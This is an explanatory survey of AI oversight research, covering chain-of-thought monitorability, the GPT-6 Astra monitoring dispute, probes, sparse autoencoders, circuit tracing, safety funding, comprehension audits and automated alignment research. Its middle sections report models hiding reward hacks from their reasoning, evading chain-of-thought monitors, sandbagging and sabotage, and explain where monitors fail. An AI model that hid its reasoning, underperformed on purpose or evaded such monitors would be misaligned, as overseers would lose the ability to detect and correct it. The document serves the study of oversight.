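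A model's reasoning could drift away from ordinary English with much more reinforcement learning, since the training rewards only the result. Developers could also damage the reasoning by grading it directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite. Grading only the answers can have a similar, weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers. A new type of network might also do long calculations without writing anything.

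Google later tested the effect of letting a grader see a model's reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that letting the grader see the reasoning caused the change.

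Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when training and releasing models. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. One possible way to measure it is to alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that 12 × 7 is 84 and then has to add 9. If a researcher changes the 84 to 94 and the model answers 103, it was using the written number. If it still answers 93, it probably did the calculation outside the written reasoning.

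"Chain of Thought Monitorability" does not argue that companies should keep a model's reasoning readable above all else. Grading the reasoning during training might make a model so much safer that it would be worth doing even if the reasoning became somewhat harder to monitor. The paper also takes no position on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought. Users could report problems they saw in it, but a company might then train the model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable.

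### GPT-6 Astra

Early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The company welcomed this because a model that cannot control how it writes its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. Larger models had slightly more control, but more post-training and longer reasoning reduced it.

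OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card gives figures from OpenAI and UK AISI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
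| Difficulty of the mathematics it can do without written reasoning, as a time horizon | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning alone, after testers told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The second row comes from UK AISI, which warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. The institute also had little time for its tests and did not complete the ones involving long tasks with tools.

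In one test, knowing about a monitor made Astra's reasoning less revealing, even though nobody had told it to evade the monitor. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch the model secretly underperforming in tests.

Other results were better. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests, though OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority. When a secret task required written reasoning, monitors always found that reasoning. OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay from September 2026, objects that even when a harmful task requires writing, the model may not need to write anything that looks harmful. The objection is sound, and Korbak and colleagues had made much the same point a year earlier.

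In most of these tests, researchers had told Astra to misbehave, so the results show what it can do but give little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol does. But the critical essay points out that some of that evidence also comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which has become a less reliable source.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

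Just before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A network with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs numbers through the same block of layers several times before writing a token. If the 100-layer network in the earlier example sent its numbers through a block of 20 layers three extra times, its effective depth would be 160 layers. The 1,000-step calculation would then need only seven passes, and the model could do more of the work between written tokens. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

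The report alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. He was also concerned that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

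Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out intermediate steps during long calculations. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad but then judged the design "less bad than I assumed".

Many critics were more worried about what would come next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Each company has a reason to add depth if that makes its models cheaper, but the resulting loss of monitorability also harms everyone else. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the promise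 as vague and calls on the company to name the limit.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki helped write the 2025 paper asking developers to report how monitorable their models are. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

The two sides also disagree about what caused the decline. OpenAI attributes it mainly to Astra's greater intelligence. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.

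*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence does not fully explain Astra's time horizon of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning. The essay's estimate, based on Astra's general abilities, is five to nine minutes. It suggests other possible causes, including recurrent depth, accidental training pressure on the reasoning, and pre-training text that discusses how companies monitor AI. It adds that OpenAI's explanation, greater intelligence, would be worse news if true, because a company can abandon a technique that makes its models harder to read but will be much more reluctant to give up intelligence.

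### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examined the causes more systematically. It used two indirect measures of monitorability. One was how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, which bears on whether it needs to write out its reasoning. The other was how well it can control the text of its chain of thought, which bears on whether readers can take that text at face value.

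Models with better pre-training reasoned better without a chain of thought. The study measured pre-training quality by perplexity, with lower perplexity meaning better pre-training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average prediction error, −log p. If the average error is 2.0, the perplexity is about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. If the error falls to 1.8, the perplexity falls to about 6.0.

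Some changes to a network's architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The reinforcement learning result is the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in March, when more post-training was associated with less control. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI, had already noticed in September that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models.

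OpenAI forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that monitorability falls as perplexity does, and asks all leading companies to publish both measures for their models. Companies can't easily avoid lowering perplexity, because pre-training works by reducing prediction error.

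OpenAI acknowledges that the study's measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its reasoning text may not use that ability to deceive anyone. The forecast therefore mainly concerns how far overseers can rely on a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehavior, though one that does would still be a useful warning.

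Government researchers see the same trend. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, tests of unreleased models reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had shown that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

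Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. For example, if half of a model's outputs are harmful, reasoning that always reveals whether an output will be harmful carries one bit of information about harmfulness, while reasoning that looks the same either way carries none. Nobody has to label the reasoning as good or bad, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

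The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been altered. These results are encouraging, but a monitor can predict an output from a model's reasoning without learning the motive for it. For example, a model could write that it is about to delete a file but give a false reason.

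### Probes

OpenAI says Astra's results make it more important to develop methods that do not depend on the chain of thought. One option is to read the network's internal activity. For each token, every layer of a large model produces a list of thousands of numbers. Developers can record all of these numbers, but they are not labeled.

A probe is a small program that looks for one thing in these lists. To train it, researchers collect the activity from many examples that people have labeled, such as honest and deceptive answers. After training, the probe takes a new list z and returns a probability:

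p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a single number. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, z = (2, −1), and training produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·z + b is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1, or 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 82%.

Researchers check a probe on new examples, preferably about different subjects, in case it has learned to recognize a topic or a tone. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its accuracy reflects the probe's own ability to learn labels more than the information in the model. Neither check shows that the model uses the information. Researchers can test that by changing the activity along the direction w and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

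In 2025 Nix Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe that looks for deception in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. Rare deception would still be hard to find. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that such probes were promising but not yet a robust defense.

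Probes also need correct labels. If an AI has fooled the people who label the examples, a probe can fail in the same way as the reporter in the guarded vault.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe only for something they have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels and looks for recurring patterns instead. It is meant to address superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

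Suppose a network uses two units to represent "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" as (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who watches only the first unit sees it respond to cats, cars and taxes. The two numbers together show which concept is present, as long as there is only one at a time. In a network with thousands of units, a few concepts could be present at once and still be told apart, because there is room for many combinations that hardly overlap.

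A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activity z and turns it into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero. Each entry stands for one possible feature. A second step tries to rebuild the original list from f, giving an approximation ẑ. Training minimizes

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where the first part is the error in rebuilding the list and the second is a penalty for using features. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones.

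The output is a set of unnamed features. A person or another AI reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. To test the guess, researchers can turn the feature up or down. In 2024 an Anthropic team found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they turned the feature far up, the model claimed to be the bridge.

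Researchers can also feed the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much worse it performs. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with an autoencoder that had 16 million features. With the rebuilt activity, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so someone reading the features would have missed much of what the model was using.

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team found that simple probes recognized harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and made further work on autoencoders a lower priority. So more features do not necessarily make a better detector. But this result covers one kind of task, in which the researchers knew what they were looking for. Autoencoders may be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

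### Tracing a computation

Probes and autoencoders show what information is present in a model. To find out how the model uses it, researchers change part of a computation and measure the effect on the rest. They start with a prompt and a guess about which features or units matter, and they get a map of which parts influence which others and how strongly.

In the March 2025 study that also covered Claude's way of adding, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, Austin. To check this, they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital.

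This is stronger evidence than a pattern that only appears alongside an answer, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making it. But removing a part can seem to have no effect even when the network normally relies on it, because networks sometimes have backup parts that take over.

Tracing was also slow and incomplete. The Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the map for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, and a coding agent may write many thousands of words during one task.

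### Whether single neurons make sense

Superposition gave researchers a reason to build autoencoders instead of studying a network one neuron at a time. In an often-cited example from a 2020 article, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others found a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. For example, a neuron that was positive for French text and negative for computer code would look mixed to someone who ignored the sign, but each direction would have a clear meaning.

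In November, Anthropic researchers reported a related finding in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1", that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still help represent chess in one text and cooking in another. An observer who knew the context could tell which concept the neuron was helping to represent.

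If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers will have an easier starting point. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so researchers can study them without relying on an imperfect reconstruction, and they know how many there are. But if 90% of a network's million neurons each had one main function, 100,000 would still be unclear, and the rest might also have less obvious functions. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain what thousands of them do together.

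The older view may also still be right about concepts, because a network can spread one concept across many neurons even if each neuron has a fairly clear job.

### What a superhuman system would require

An overseer who finds no sign of deception inside a model needs to know how much of the model the search covered. The largest autoencoder in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could name them all. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

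How much it matters that the tools are incomplete depends on what they are used for. Suppose a harmful plan involves five concepts, and the tools have an independent 60% chance of detecting each one. They have about a 99% chance of detecting at least one concept, but only about an 8% chance of detecting all five. Incomplete tools may therefore be good enough to raise an alarm about a plan long before they are good enough to explain it. The gaps may not be independent, however, since a method that misses one unusual concept may miss others like it.

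A superhuman system may also use concepts for which people have no word. Nobody would know how to label examples of such a concept, so a probe couldn't be trained to detect it. An autoencoder might find the concept, but people would see only texts that seem to have nothing in common, and they might discard it as noise or give it a misleading name. To understand it, they would need something like the new words that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, or the puzzles that taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas.

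### Explanations written by AI

People cannot describe millions of features by hand, so they increasingly need AI to do it. In 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron had been active and wrote a short description. It then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text. The description scored higher the closer these predictions came to the neuron's real activity.

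Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The method matters more than this early result because people can check the score without understanding the neuron or trusting the AI that described it.

A description can still score well by predicting a neuron's activity on ordinary text, yet fail on the rare text that matters most. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues studied such descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. They also found little evidence that the neurons caused the model's behavior in the way the descriptions implied.

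Even if people cannot follow a system's concepts, they could come to trust an explanation of it that correctly predicts the results of experiments. An overseer could choose changes to the network at random, ask for a prediction of what each would do, and then make the changes. A false explanation would eventually lead to wrong predictions if the experiments covered the part it got wrong, but the overseer would not know whether they had covered it.

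Korbak and colleagues suggest checking a model's written reasoning against its internal activity by comparing the parts of the chain of thought that a monitor flags as important with the parts that stand out in the network's activity. If a model's stated reason for choosing a supplier is the low price, changing its internal representation of the price should change its choice.

In a 2025 paper, Been Kim and colleagues propose a more cooperative approach, which they call *agentic interpretability*. A person holds a long conversation with the model rather than only inspecting it from outside. The model works out what the person already understands and adapts its explanations to teach them how it thinks. The approach succeeds if the person understands the model better and can, for example, predict its behavior more accurately. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn some superhuman concepts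 this way instead of falling further behind.

The method's proponents acknowledge that it gives up completeness for interaction and is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model may be deceptive. A deceptive model could use what it knows about a person's understanding to mislead them. The method is also hard to evaluate, because each person's questions and abilities affect the result. It is best used to help people check more by other means, for example by teaching an overseer enough about a new concept to design an experiment.

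### Hopes and doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He wanted a tool like a brain scan, which developers could use to check a model for dangerous tendencies before releasing it. The findings about neurons make this more plausible than it was when many researchers expected every neuron to be an uninterpretable mixture.

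Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who worked out how a network does clock arithmetic, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though he still considers it worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. The coverage problem supports this view, since a search that may have missed much of the network can reveal deception but can't rule it out. Korbak and colleagues likewise expected reliable tools for overseeing agents to require further breakthroughs.

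In a December 2026 explanation of the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Researchers can study this problem even with incomplete interpretability tools. They can compare a model's internal activity in situations where training changed its behavior with its activity in situations where it did not, and look for what failed to carry over. Because they know how the model behaved in both, they can test an explanation by using it to improve the training and then measuring the behavior again. They couldn't measure the result this way for conduct that people can't judge.

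## How far the research has come

How quickly methods for overseeing AI improve depends partly on how many people work on them. In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates come from lists of 70 technical organizations and 45 others, whose sizes were judged mainly from their websites. The lists miss many researchers, particularly academics, whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety. They can also miscount staff at the organizations they include. For example, they show 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18.

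Safety staff at large companies are even harder to count from outside. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated their number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 lists had only 25 safety and governance staff. Half a year of hiring can hardly explain the difference, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of safety work.

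Only a small part of this work is mainly about systems more capable than their overseers. On the 2025 list, ARC and three groups working on agent foundations, which includes the tiling theorems, had a total of 12 staff. The list has no category for people who study debate or weak-to-strong generalization, so it does not show the full number. The field may also be growing faster than these counts suggest. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025, though not all of them will find jobs in it.

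### What the papers are about

Three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted 55,794 papers since 2019. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which amounts to 999 papers without counting that year's NeurIPS. The table shows some of the topics.

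| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Resistance to attacks, and testing by simulated attack | 584 | 25% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | 9 | 0.4% |

The last four topics deal most directly with systems that their overseers cannot judge or trust. Together they make up about 10% of the safety papers and 0.4% of all the papers. Some interpretability research is also relevant to superhuman systems, but an abstract rarely shows whether a method would still work on such systems.

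The count leaves out reports, blog posts and papers that were never presented at a conference. This matters most for theory, where ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, for example, was not a conference paper. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a much broader collection of hundreds of millions of articles, with data through 2023. It too found that safety research was growing fast but remained a tiny part of AI research.

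### Where the money comes from

Funding has grown faster than staff or papers. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures are self-reported and count money promised, some of which grantees will spend over several years.

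Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million for work on superhuman systems, went to Resolution, a new organization whose chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented AI safety via debate. Resolution says $108 million is certain and the rest depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Governments give much less. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding when the institute announced 60 grants from it.

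The field depends heavily on one funder. Among the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy for support, while no more than 10 credit any other philanthropic funder. Further growth may depend on the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Safety research would get only part of that. Stan also points to a conflict, since the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' value.

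In some parts of the field, money is no longer the main limit. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main thing keeping it from doing more.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Resources promised to a safety team do not always reach it. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to solve what it called superintelligence alignment. OpenAI warned in the announcement, quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it.

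The team produced the weak-to-strong experiments within six months. But people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received the computing power it was promised. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had not made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

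Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved their team's work into its other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were becoming "increasingly marginalized" at the company. OpenAI continued to study the subject, and its later work includes the reward-seeking experiments and the studies of how well people can monitor chains of thought. OpenAI also kept the idea of an automated alignment researcher, which is now central to its plans.

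### MIRI's theoretical program

MIRI gave up its research program for a different reason. It began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, the year of the first tiling paper, and pursued more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. It then scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy (MIRI, 2024). In 2024 it made policy and communications its priority because they seemed the most promising way to serve its mission.

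The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's newsletter called this a parting of ways, but Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he was out of a job. The team's members kept working independently, and Demski's tiling theorems came out in 2025. MIRI now tries to persuade governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI and to build an "off-switch" for it.

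### From research to practice

Published methods do little for safety if companies don't use them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, to train or supervise the models it sells.

The nearest counterexample is probably OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to give such critics to the people who rate its models' answers. Companies also use AI to help with oversight in other ways. They have AI systems score conduct against written principles, and Anthropic has Claude revise training examples to fit its constitution.

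Whether they contradict the finding depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2022 definition, which covers supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. An AI grader that applies written rules to millions of answers saves labor, but was not necessarily designed to judge a model stronger than itself. The finding therefore seems right about debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, but too sweeping if it includes every kind of AI assistance. Companies also keep much of their training secret, so they may use methods they have not documented.

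Meanwhile, the volume of AI work has made human oversight harder. Research on scalable oversight mostly concerns work that is too difficult for people to judge, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work may overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also says that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

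Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in code changes at 224 organizations that publish AI software openly. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes.

Each line of code was getting less attention, but reviewers were not necessarily working less. If they had made as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was much lower, in some measurements below 30%, for accounts that submit very many changes, often with automated tools. Leading AI companies do not publish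 comparable figures, and their practices may differ from those of open projects.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to check directly whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. A comprehension audit works like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. An independent auditor with access to the company's code and experiments chooses a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and studies it without telling the team.
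2. The auditor calls the team to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already know.
3. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.
4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to understand each important part, but nobody has to understand all of them.
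5. After a failure, the company pauses further development of the work and the release of any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a department its right to release anything.

A company can discover a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of its projects. If a fraction f of the projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only one in 20 would, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs such as a lack of human review.

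The audits do not require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do this reliably. A team could therefore pass if it understood its training code thoroughly but had little idea what aims the trained model has. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and accept that the audits do not make automated research safe.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Companies could object that the audits would slow them down while their competitors carried on, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it. Both problems would be smaller if governments required the audits and companies could not choose their auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

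### What researchers list as unsolved

In May 2026 researchers met in Singapore to update a shared list of priorities, which they published in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. Because such a broad group had to agree on the list, it is a fairly cautious account of the problems nobody knows how to solve.

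Several open problems concern loss of control. Researchers still need tests that work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or pretend to be aligned. They need ways to measure a model's ability to undermine human control and its tendency to do so. They also need ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because companies increasingly use AI for internal oversight and the people in charge may struggle to understand the arrangement.

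The Consensus also calls for clear red lines, or limits that an AI system must not cross, but these are hard to write. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automating AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the risk it represents. For example, a rule against letting AI write more than 95% of a company's code is easy to check but is a poor measure of whether people are still in control.

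According to the Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Consensus also devotes more space to societal resilience than its 2025 version did. Societal resilience means preparing society to withstand the failures that still happen.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed outside review of Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on high-stakes settings, including some material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

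METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

METR became more concerned after seeing the withheld material, because some of the examples in it suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. That gap is a strong argument for letting outsiders see what companies leave out of their public reports.

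METR agreed because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will eventually stop applying. A company that relies on it has to make a new case whenever it trains a stronger model. A case based on good monitoring or a good understanding of the models' aims could still hold for more capable models, but METR did not find the evidence for such a case convincing.

Jakub Pachocki similarly wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, even though his own company would have to slow down. This means that the companies' methods are improving too slowly for the models they intend to build, not that current models are already out of control.

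### Having AI do the research

The companies' main plan for catching up is to have AI do much of the safety research. An AI can work day and night, and a company can run thousands of copies of it. If AI also speeds up capability research, safety researchers may have to use it too or fall further behind.

The best evidence for the plan comes from problems with a clear measure of success. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, which is impressive because the comparison was with specialists rather than an untreated model. But each failure already had a test, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again.

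Much of a researcher's work is deciding which problems matter and which ideas deserve months of effort, before there is any result to score. Also in August, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests this kind of judgement. Models chose the better AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

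With only 92 pairs, the best model's 60% score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. OpenAI has also reported that Astra did weaker work on safety-research tasks.

The human figure shows that the task is hard for people too, since experts often disagree about which research is promising. A model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right. But if models have better judgement than the experts, *TASTE* scores can't show it, and a company would need some other reason to trust the models' choices.

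A modest difference in judgement can matter a lot. Suppose an AI writes 64 research proposals, one of which is clearly the best, and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win six comparisons. A judge who chooses correctly 60% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) of picking it. At 77% accuracy the chance is about 21%, and for a judge who guesses it is 1.6%. The example is simplified, since real proposals differ in how easy they are to compare, but weak judgement does more damage as the number of ideas grows, and AI can produce very many of them.

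In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and computers checked every step of the proof. But the models that Wang tested that month could not reliably predict which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Training works best on results that somebody can score, so it may improve AI's ability to solve alignment problems faster than its ability to choose which ones to work on.

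Resolution plans to take advantage of this difference. It argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical results can be checked in more ways than results from experiments that only aim to raise a score. Its staff will use AI for mathematical reasoning about alignment and test the results on small and medium-sized models. A computer can verify that a tiling theorem follows from its assumptions, but people will still have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether those assumptions describe a real AI system.

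Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He expects empirical work, such as running experiments on models, to be easier for people to evaluate than conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument for safety is sound. He hopes that automating the empirical work first will produce tools that help with the rest. The results so far fit his expectation, but nobody has yet shown that success at reducing measured failures makes AI, or the people using it, better at conceptual work.

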